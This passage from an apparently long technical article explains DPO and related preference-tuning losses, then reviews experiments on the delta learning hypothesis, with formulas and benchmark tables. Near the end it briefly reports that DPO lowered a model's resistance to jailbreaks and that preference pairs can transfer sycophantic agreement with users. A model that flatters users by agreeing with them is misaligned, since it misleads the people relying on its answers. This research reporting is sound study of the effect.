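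DPO puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. Each response then has an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and DPO minimises the logistic-regression loss on the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

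The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. At the toy optimum for $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the utilities minus 0.77, the logarithm of 2.15.

For each pair, DPO computes the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and a reference model. It samples no new responses during training, so Winata and colleagues class it as an offline method. The reference model needs to resemble the source of the responses. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for a chatbot dataset, so they began their DPO run by fine-tuning one on the preferred responses.

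DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, there is enough data and the models can represent the solution. In practice, their results differ. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. These experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters, and the evidence on which method is better has grown since.

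### What one DPO update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}_{\text{up}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{down}}\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the term marked "up" raises the preferred response's log-probability, as SFT does, and the term marked "down" lowers the rejected response's. If both responses begin with the same words, the two pushes on those words cancel, and training acts only from the first word that differs. This keeps training from reinforcing a habit such as opening every answer with "Great question!". The pushes on the phrase cancel when both responses begin with it, and if raters do not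 care about it, the pushes balance out on average across pairs where only one response does.

The weight is larger for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. It is 0.5 for every pair when training begins, because the policy and the reference model are identical. It falls to 0.27 if the implicit reward of the preferred response is one point higher than that of the rejected response, and rises to 0.73 if it is one point lower.

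These weights also determine where training stops. At the optimum, B's implicit reward is one point above A's. B wins 73% of their comparisons, and each win has a weight of 0.27. A wins the other 27%, and each win has a weight of 0.73. Frequency times weight is the same for both, so the opposing updates cancel and the gap stays at one point.

A response can lose some comparisons and still become more likely. Pan and colleagues prove, for an idealised DPO step, that a response's probability rises if its win rate in the data exceeds the win rate the model predicts for it. At the start of training, the model predicts 50% for every response. Against random candidates, A wins 39% of the time, B 62% and C 80%, so A becomes less likely while B and C become more likely, even though B is often rejected. On a single pair, however, the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities,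 so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely.

Training can fail without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted loss that raised $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowered $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The model's summaries of Reddit posts were mostly the word "when", repeated. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, explain this failure using a one-token response. The push on the token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability. The push weakens as SFT raises $p$, so training settles, but it grows when training lowers $p$, from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and the loss has no minimum.

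DPO's weight prevents this only if the gap grows large enough. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as more stable than RLHF, but Mao and colleagues report that it is still unstable on maths data, where the two responses in many pairs are nearly identical. In one of their examples, the preferred answer contains "3 + 5 = 8" and the rejected one "3 + 5 = 7". Suppose the reference model gives 8 and 7 equal probabilities, and training has already moved them to 0.8 and 0.05. The difference in log-ratios is then 2.8, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the difference in implicit reward is only 0.28. The weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43, so DPO still pushes the wrong digit down almost as hard as at the start.

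### Dividing the preferred distribution by the rejected one

Pan and colleagues give another formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, which does not mention utilities. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the data draw the two responses independently of each other, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

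If the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, the pair in which $a$ beats $b$ has probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair has probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Logistic regression sets the difference in implicit reward between $a$ and $b$ equal to the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. The implicit reward of each response is therefore $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, and solving for the policy gives the formula.

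SFT on the preferred responses has $\pi_w$ as its target. DPO starts from the reference model and raises the responses that are more common among the preferred ones than among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that the same policy also minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_w) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_l) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The three terms reward closeness to the preferred responses, distance from the rejected ones and closeness to the reference model. The policy is the first argument of each divergence, whereas in SFT the data come first. This objective, unlike SFT's, therefore lets the policy concentrate on some of the preferred responses.

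Ordinary preference pairs violate the independence assumption, because a rater picks the winner and the loser from the same two candidates. In the toy case, the loser is another A 76% of the time when A wins, but A is the loser 66% of the time when C wins. Under independence, both figures would be 73%, A's share of all rejected responses.

The error is modest here. A, B and C make up 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16 of the winners and 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04 of the losers, so their winner-to-loser ratios are 0.65, 1.60 and 3.95. At $\beta = 1$ the formula predicts 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, while the true optimum is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At $\beta = 0.5$ it predicts 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, while the true optimum is 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The formula gets the order right but understates how far DPO moves the policy.

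The assumption fits better when the preferred and rejected responses come from separate sources and no rater chooses between them, as with the Olmo 3 pairs, which come from a large and a small model. The formula then holds even if the Bradley-Terry model does not. But the ratio measures how the two models differ, including in ways that no reader cares about. If the large model is twice as likely as the small one to produce a response, the formula multiplies that response's weight by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, at $\beta = 0.1$.

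Pan and colleagues note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the optimum in the toy example gives C a probability above 99.9%. Real training may stop well before the optimum, so the number of training steps and the learning rate, like $\beta$, limit the change.

### Other losses

Training on negative examples is older than DPO and did not begin with human preferences. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a training penalty on unwanted tokens, such as words that had already appeared, so they needed no raters.

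Welleck and colleagues' penalty for an unwanted token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to the token's score has size $p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. Rafailov and colleagues also called their failed baseline "unlikelihood", but its gradient grows as $p$ falls. The summaries full of "when" are therefore evidence against subtracting log-probabilities, not against Welleck and colleagues' penalty.

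Later methods apply negative examples to whole responses:

| Method | Data needed | Loss in words | Why it was proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | A text to imitate and a list of unwanted tokens | SFT loss plus a penalty on the probability of each unwanted token | Models trained by SFT wrote dull, repetitive text |
| SLiC-HF | Preferred-rejected pairs | A penalty until the preferred response's log-probability leads by a fixed margin, plus an SFT term | A simpler and cheaper alternative to PPO |
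| IPO | Preferred-rejected pairs | Squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed target | To avoid assuming that a utility for each response explains choices between them |
| ORPO | Preferred-rejected pairs | SFT loss on the preferred response plus a penalty that shrinks as its odds rise above the rejected one's | To combine SFT and preference training in one stage, with no reference model |
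| SimPO | Preferred-rejected pairs | Like DPO, but with the average log-probability per token, a required margin and no reference model | To simplify DPO |
| KTO | Single responses, each labelled good or bad | Raises good responses and lowers bad ones relative to the reference model, with an effect that levels off | To learn from feedback that does not come in pairs |

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) showed that its method could learn from human comparisons of another model's responses. This matters to developers who want to reuse old data, because RLHF and DPO in their original form start from the policy's own responses.

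The losses also differ in how they treat the strength of a preference. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses, and training can set the gap between them freely. For DPO and IPO, the gap is the difference in log-ratios to the reference model. For SLiC-HF, it is the difference in log-probabilities, here without the SFT term:

| How often the better response wins | DPO gap (β = 1) | IPO gap (target 1) | SLiC-HF gap (margin 1) |
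|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 |

SLiC-HF keeps only the order of the two responses, so a response that wins 73% of the time ends up as far ahead as one that always wins. IPO makes the gap between the responses proportional to the margin of victory, which preserves some of the strength of the preference and keeps the gap from exceeding the target. DPO preserves the most information about strength, but only if the Bradley-Terry model holds and raters sometimes disagree.

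Most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so the preferred response has won every recorded comparison. DPO can then always lower its loss on that pair by widening the gap between the two responses. It has to learn how strong the preference is from similar prompts, where similar responses sometimes lose. If the model is large enough to memorise each pair, this information has little effect, and a fixed target for the gap, like IPO's, becomes more attractive.

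### Feedback without pairs

A chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects labels for single responses, so users don't have to read two answers to the same question. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) can train on these labels. *InstructionCP* (2024) states in a brief review of training methods that KTO requires only a label for whether a response is desirable for its prompt.

Single labels can separate supply from preference, provided that the developer keeps the bad ones. Suppose the toy model answers 1,000 users, who approve of A 40% of the time, B 60% and C 80%:

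| Response | Times shown | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| B | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 20 |

A developer who saves only the approved responses has three times as many copies of A as of C, and SFT on them would make A the most common answer. The thumbs-down labels show that A is common among the approved responses because the model wrote it so often, and that users like it least.

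Mao and colleagues propose another loss for single labels, bidirectional negative feedback (BNF). Its push on each token is strongest when the token's probability equals the reference model's, and weakens as training moves the probability in either direction. This limits how far the probability of a bad response can fall, without comparing that response with a good one. They tuned Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with BNF and compared it with DPO and SimPO versions of the same model on Wild-Bench, a test built from real user requests. The BNF version had an Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head results) of 1186, and the other two each had 1181.

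Dropping the comparison from the loss therefore did not hurt performance on that test. But the training data still came from pairs. A reward model had scored five responses to each prompt, and Mao and colleagues used the best and the worst, so each prompt had one good and one bad example judged by the same standard. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are less consistent. One user may approve of any answer that is not wrong, while another may reject a correct answer for being too long, and hard questions may attract more thumbs-down labels than easy ones. In a pair, the same rater judges two responses to the same question, so these differences largely cancel.

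## Does the gain come from the contrast or from better preferred responses?

DPO can improve a model in two ways. The preferred responses may be better than what the model usually writes, so making them more likely helps, as it would in SFT. Or the model may learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, in which case the preferred response doesn't have to be very good. Most preference datasets can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because their preferred responses are both good in themselves and better than the rejected ones.

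Two teams tested this by tuning the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on varied data. The model is an open one from the Allen Institute for AI, with 8 billion parameters, and has been through SFT but not preference tuning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, concluded that a clear difference in quality between the two responses can be enough to improve the model, even when neither is better than what it already writes. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and that of the rejected response much less.

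### Pairs of weak responses

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model with an Arena rating above 1100. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1091. They then tuned two Llama models with higher ratings, 1103 and 1176, once by SFT on the preferred responses and once by DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before tuning | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on pairs |
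|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as expected when models imitate weaker ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the larger model's score fell from 78.2 to 59.9 with SFT but rose to 81.1 with DPO, which used the same preferred responses. DPO's average gains were only 1.2 and 0.6 points, so most of the difference between the methods comes from SFT lowering the scores.

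The idea behind this result, called the delta learning hypothesis, is that for some pairs, SFT on the preferred response fails to improve the model or makes it worse, while preference tuning on the pair makes the model's own responses better than the preferred one.

In a stricter test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the preferred responses itself, so they were no better than what it could already produce. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the 8B model's own responses to 50,000 prompts lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.3. When Geng and colleagues swapped the labels, training the 8B model to prefer the smaller model's responses, the average fell to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is weak evidence by itself, but the drop with swapped labels makes it more convincing that the direction of the contrast mattered.

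### Counting bold sections

Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a program could measure quality exactly, by counting the bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. They trained it on about 16,000 examples in which the number of sections was fixed:

| Training | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|
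| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section responses lowered the model's number of sections towards three. DPO with the same kind of response as the preferred one raised it to 81, and in one example the tuned model made almost every word a bold heading. SFT can also overshoot. Training on nine-section responses led to an average of 24.6 sections, which simple imitation does not explain.

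The formula for DPO's optimum in terms of the preferred and rejected distributions shows how this can happen. Suppose the number of sections, $k$, follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1 among preferred responses, and mean 2 and variance 1 among rejected ones. (Real counts are whole numbers and cannot be negative, but the normal distribution keeps the algebra short.) The logarithm of the ratio between the two is then

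$$\log\frac{\pi_w(k)}{\pi_l(k)} = \frac{(k-2)^2-(k-3)^2}{2} = k-2.5$$

Each extra section adds one to the log ratio, however many sections there already are. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the reference probability by $e^{10(k-2.5)}$. If the reference model's counts have mean 5.9 and variance 4, the result is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(k-5.9)^2}{8}\Big)\,e^{10k} \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(k-45.9)^2}{8}\Big)$$

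In this calculation, the average rises from 5.9 sections to 45.9, while perfect SFT would lower it to 3. If both responses have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 and the average stays at 5.9. If the labels are reversed, the model is pushed equally strongly in the opposite direction, until it reaches zero sections. The experiment showed all three effects. But 45.9 is not a forecast of the measured 81.1, because Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length, with $\beta$ at 5 or 10.

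The toy case also shows why DPO overshoots. Suppose readers like extra sections up to eight and dislike any more. Fewer than one in three million of the toy preferred responses has more than eight sections, so the dataset would look the same as if readers wanted as many as possible. The pairs show that readers prefer more sections but not where to stop, so the developer's choice of $\beta$ and of when to end training determines how many sections the model writes.

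The toy optimum also doesn't depend on how good the responses are. If preferred responses averaged nine sections and rejected ones eight, the log ratio would be $k - 8.5$, and the model would again end at 45.9. Only the gap between the averages matters, so raising the preferred average by one has the same effect as lowering the rejected average by one.

A neural network uses the same parameters to produce bold headings in short and long responses, so training on pairs with two and three sections can also raise the probability of a response with 81. Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response could never appear in the data, but this idealised result does not rule out such extrapolation because the proof treats every response as separate.

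### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

A count is a very simple measure of quality. Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether contrast could also help when the teachers make many kinds of mistake, so they studied logistic regression, where they could prove a result.

The task is to label random points as positive or negative. Each classifier is an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions, and it labels a point positive if the point's direction is less than 90 degrees from the arrow. One arrow, $\theta^*$, labels every point correctly. Any other arrow's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70%, and 72 degrees gives 60%.

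Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns from two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy. For each point, the better teacher's label is the preferred response and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. When the teachers agree, the two responses are identical, so their updates cancel and the student learns nothing. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label, which is right more often than not.

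Averaged over many points, the student moves along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. The part of each teacher's arrow that lies along $\theta^*$ is the cosine of its angle, which is 0.588 for the better teacher and 0.309 for the worse one. Their difference is 0.279, so the update has a part that points the right way. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. The first small step improves the student if

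$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, and each $e$ is the part of that arrow perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side measures the useful part of the update, which is 0.096 in this example. The right side is large only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's errors.

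In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the right side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student, even if neither teacher is better than the student.

The theorem explains the direction of the gain better than its size. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the student in this example reaches at most 80.2%, up from 80%. If it keeps moving in the same direction, its accuracy eventually falls to 57%, below both teachers, because the teachers' errors accumulate along with the useful signal. With ten unrelated pairs of teachers instead of one, the errors would partly cancel, and the student could reach 81.7%.

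### Matching a recipe built on stronger models

Geng and colleagues then tried contrast on a full-scale recipe. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected responses to 271,000 prompts, many from models with about 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o had scored them to form the pairs, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used a small model for every preferred response and an even smaller one from the same family for every rejected response. They did not use a judge. They tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT by DPO and averaged eleven benchmarks:

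| DPO data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several models, many much larger | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data but did not clearly beat it, since their score of 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds, and the Tülu 3 developers had also picked their best run. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when using its developers' own preference data. Relabeling the best weak pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the results. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and the model trained on those labels scored 62.9.

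In the best run, Qwen 3B and the starting model are about equally good on average, but Qwen 3B is better on seven of the eleven benchmarks. One of these is MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scores 63.1 and the starting model scores 31.2. Those seven benchmarks account for about 85% of the run's total gain, so better preferred responses could explain much of the gain. They do not explain all of it, because DPO also raised the score on each of the four benchmarks where Qwen 3B was weaker, by between 0.2 and 7.3 points.

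The run with Qwen 1.5B is a cleaner test, because that model is weaker than the starting model on nine of the eleven benchmarks. DPO still raised the starting model's scores on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2, the starting model scored 76.0, and the tuned model scored 79.8. The average gain across the nine benchmarks was 1.7 points. Contrast between weak responses therefore helps, but by much less than the 6.2-point gain of the best run.

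Geng and colleagues measured how large the contrast has to be by pairing the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The gain grew with the gap in average rating until the gap reached about 0.55, after which further increases made little difference. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

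Two of the 21 pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. Their rejected responses were much better than the starting model's own. Training lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid good behaviour. If so, a positive gap between the two responses isn't enough, and the quality of the rejected response also matters.

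In the same experiment, SFT helped only when the preferred responses came from a model stronger than the starting model, and its gains grew with that model's strength. DPO gained less from Qwen 1.5B's responses than from better ones, but once the preferred responses were about as good as the starting model's own, further improvement added little. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. Geng and colleagues caution that the starting model had already been through SFT on human and GPT-4o responses, which may have limited what more SFT could add.

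Contrast also transfers the larger model's weaknesses. Qwen 3B scores 57.6 on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, while Qwen 1.5B scores 71.1. Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after DPO with 3B responses preferred over 1.5B responses. It fell only to 89.2 with 1.5B responses preferred over those from Qwen 0.5B, which is easier to jailbreak than 1.5B. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts may account for part of the drop.

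### Varying one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they gathered five responses from existing datasets and from Mistral models. They scored the responses with a reward model and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of preferred and rejected responses, at $\beta = 0.1$, and averaged the results of three runs.

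Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. They used the length-controlled version, which corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. They also ran MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K. The last column averages those four:

| Training | Gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four |
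|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| DPO, best over high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| DPO, best over medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best over low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best over worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| DPO, high over worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| DPO, medium over worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| DPO, low over worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| SFT on best | – | 35.8 | 68.1 |
| DPO, best over the model's fresh attempts | – | 37.6 | 68.6 |

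When the best response was the preferred one, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5, depending on which response was rejected. Scores varied more, from 25.8 to 36.5, when the worst response was always rejected and the preferred response changed. The size of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses explains little of this variation. Training on best-over-high pairs scored 2.7 points more than training on high-over-worst pairs, even though the gap was less than half as large.

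Improving the preferred response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets that held either the gap or the quality of the preferred responses roughly constant. With the gap at about 3.5, increasing the average reward of the preferred responses from −5.15 to −2.98 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. Keeping the preferred responses identical and widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 with worse rejected ones raised the score only from 31.6 to 33.0. In a similar comparison with weaker preferred responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added only 0.8 points.

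The toy calculation with bold sections does not predict this imbalance, because in it, changing the preferred responses has the same effect as changing the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues offer an explanation based on the kinds of text the rejected responses contain. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of text that are rare among the preferred responses, the ratio of preferred to rejected responses is nearly the same wherever preferred responses are common. For example, replacing a dull answer with gibberish makes the rejected response much worse, but teaches little to a model that never writes gibberish.

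The SFT results are the strongest evidence that good preferred responses can be enough. Training on the best responses alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, 97% of the gain from DPO with the best and worst responses. DPO reached 37.6 when the rejected responses were newly generated by the model being trained, and Pan and colleagues prove that this version comes close to SFT under certain conditions. On the much smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, with 4,603 prompts, SFT reached 18.7 and this version of DPO reached 19.0.

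With UltraFeedback, the quality of the preferred response dominated mainly on AlpacaEval 2. On the other four benchmarks, SFT on the best responses raised the average by 3.1 points, half of the 6.2 points from DPO with best over worst. Improving the preferred response from low to best added 2.9 points, and worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.1. With Open Assistant 2, the preferred response also mattered more on these four benchmarks, but even the best combination gained less than one point, and low over worst reduced IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5.

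The source of the rejected response may matter more than how bad it is. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the pairs with pairs that included the starting model's own best attempt out of eight. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the original preferred responses were of the best quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Replacing 20% of the pairs brought no further gain. The model's attempt became the preferred response whenever it scored higher than the existing one, so some of the benefit may have come from better preferred responses.

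### How far the two results agree

SFT is a simple way to check whether preferred responses are worth imitating. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best responses greatly improved the model's chat score, while SFT on the UltraFeedback responses that Geng and colleagues kept did harm. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict. Imitating preferred responses can bring most of the available gain when they are much better than the model's own. It helps little when they are no better, and any improvement then has to come from something else, such as the contrast.

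A developer may not know which case applies, because a response can be better than the model's own in one respect and worse in another. Tülu-3-8B-SFT would learn a good deal about mathematics from imitating Qwen 3B's responses, since Qwen 3B is far ahead in that subject. Imitating them would probably make it worse at answering questions about a passage of text, because Qwen 3B scores 31.5 on DROP, a test of this skill, while Tülu-3-8B-SFT scores 61.2. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised the MATH score by 11.4 points and left the DROP score almost unchanged, at 62.0.

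The two papers still disagree about whether DPO benefits from improving preferred responses that are already better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that this barely helped, while Pan and colleagues found that it helped a lot. Their benchmarks explain part of the difference. AlpacaEval 2 is the main measure for Pan and colleagues but only one of the eleven that Geng and colleagues average, so a 23-point gain on it would raise that average by just 2.1 points.

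This also helps explain how DPO with 3B responses could beat SFT on 72B responses, even though SFT nearly matched DPO in Pan and colleagues' chat results. SFT may have improved Tülu's conversation much more than its other skills. Earlier SFT on strong data cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams started from the same model, and Pan and colleagues still got a large gain from more SFT. But their prompts were new to the model, and their responses came from a different mix of sources.

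DPO with low over worst responses raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half of the gain from best over worst. SFT on the low responses would show more about the source of this gain than the existing experiments can, but Pan and colleagues did not run it. They also do not report how their reward model scores the starting model's own responses. If SFT on the low responses lowered the score, the 13-point gain would be a strong example of delta learning. If it raised the score to about 25, the low responses were better than the model's own.

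Good preferred responses and good contrast can also lead to similar scores. SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in Pan and colleagues' tests, and DPO on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs scored 36.1 in Geng and colleagues' tests. Qwen 3B itself scores only 17.8. The two teams generated answers with different settings, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer without access to strong responses might get a similar result from weak pairs.

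### Later tests and released models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly replicated this result with reasoning models in *Decomposing the Delta*. They tuned Nemotron-8B on worked solutions to maths problems. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, made it worse. DPO that preferred those solutions to ones from the smaller s1-3B improved it about as much as DPO on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, that a program had checked for correctness. They then took the preferred solutions from increasingly strong models while keeping s1-3B for the rejected ones. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores rose. A larger contrast or better preferred solutions could explain that rise equally well, because both increased together.

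Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that the gain comes from a correct contrast. They paired right and wrong answers from the same model in all four combinations. Average maths scores rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the pairs preferred wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning steps matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from DPO training in general, whichever response it prefers. However, reversing the labels removed the gain in Geng and colleagues' controls.

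Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report a clearer failure. They started with a preference dataset whose responses came from many models and were judged by a language model. They then kept the prompts but generated new responses with a single pair of models. Six models from several families improved on average when tuned on the original data. When tuned to prefer Qwen3-4B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, three of them got worse, and the rest improved much less or not at all. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data added 4.80 points on four benchmarks, while data from single pairs of models lowered its score by 0.14 points on average.

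Their explanation concerns features that differ between the two models but have nothing to do with quality. If the preferred model shows a feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the preferred response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. The preferred response can then be identified 75% of the time from bullet points alone, and DPO can lower its loss by teaching the model being trained to use more of them. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the difference between them stays the same. With many models, bullet points will sometimes appear in the rejected response instead. Curci and colleagues found that adding more models partly closed the gap for most of the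 models they tested, even without a judge.

This repeats the bold-section experiment, except that the developer did not choose how the paired responses differ. It also counts against the view that good preferred responses are enough, because the average result was poor even though some pairs used models with 27 or 32 billion parameters for the preferred responses. Geng and colleagues' success with OLMo-2-7B-SFT remains hard to reconcile with these failures, since they also used a single pair of models. The outcome may depend on how the two models' responses happen to differ and on which model is being tuned.

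Other work suggests that the size rule has limits. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that a stronger student did not improve when trained to prefer a 7B search model's responses to those of its 3B counterpart. On reasoning tasks where exactly one of the two responses was correct, the larger model was right only about two-thirds of the time. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs can also pass on an unwanted trait, a tendency to agree with the user, even when their content is neutral.

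Even so, developers have used delta learning in a released model, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues name it as the approach behind the pairs in which a 32B model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6B model wrote the rejected one. The contrast in those pairs is very wide, but the preferred responses are not weak, so Olmo 3 does not test the most surprising part of the hypothesis. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that such pairs and pairs labelled by a judge complement each other, and that neither kind is simply better.

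## What is gained by comparing the model's own attempts?

A developer who has one good response to each prompt can make preference pairs without hiring raters, by using that response as the preferred one and having the model write the rejected one. Pan and colleagues tried this with DPO and got nearly the same result as SFT on the good responses alone. A short calculation explains why and shows what a developer has to add to make the model's own attempts useful.

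### Attempts that nobody judges

Suppose training simply raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the current model has just written the rejected response. The average gradient of the rejected response's log-probability is

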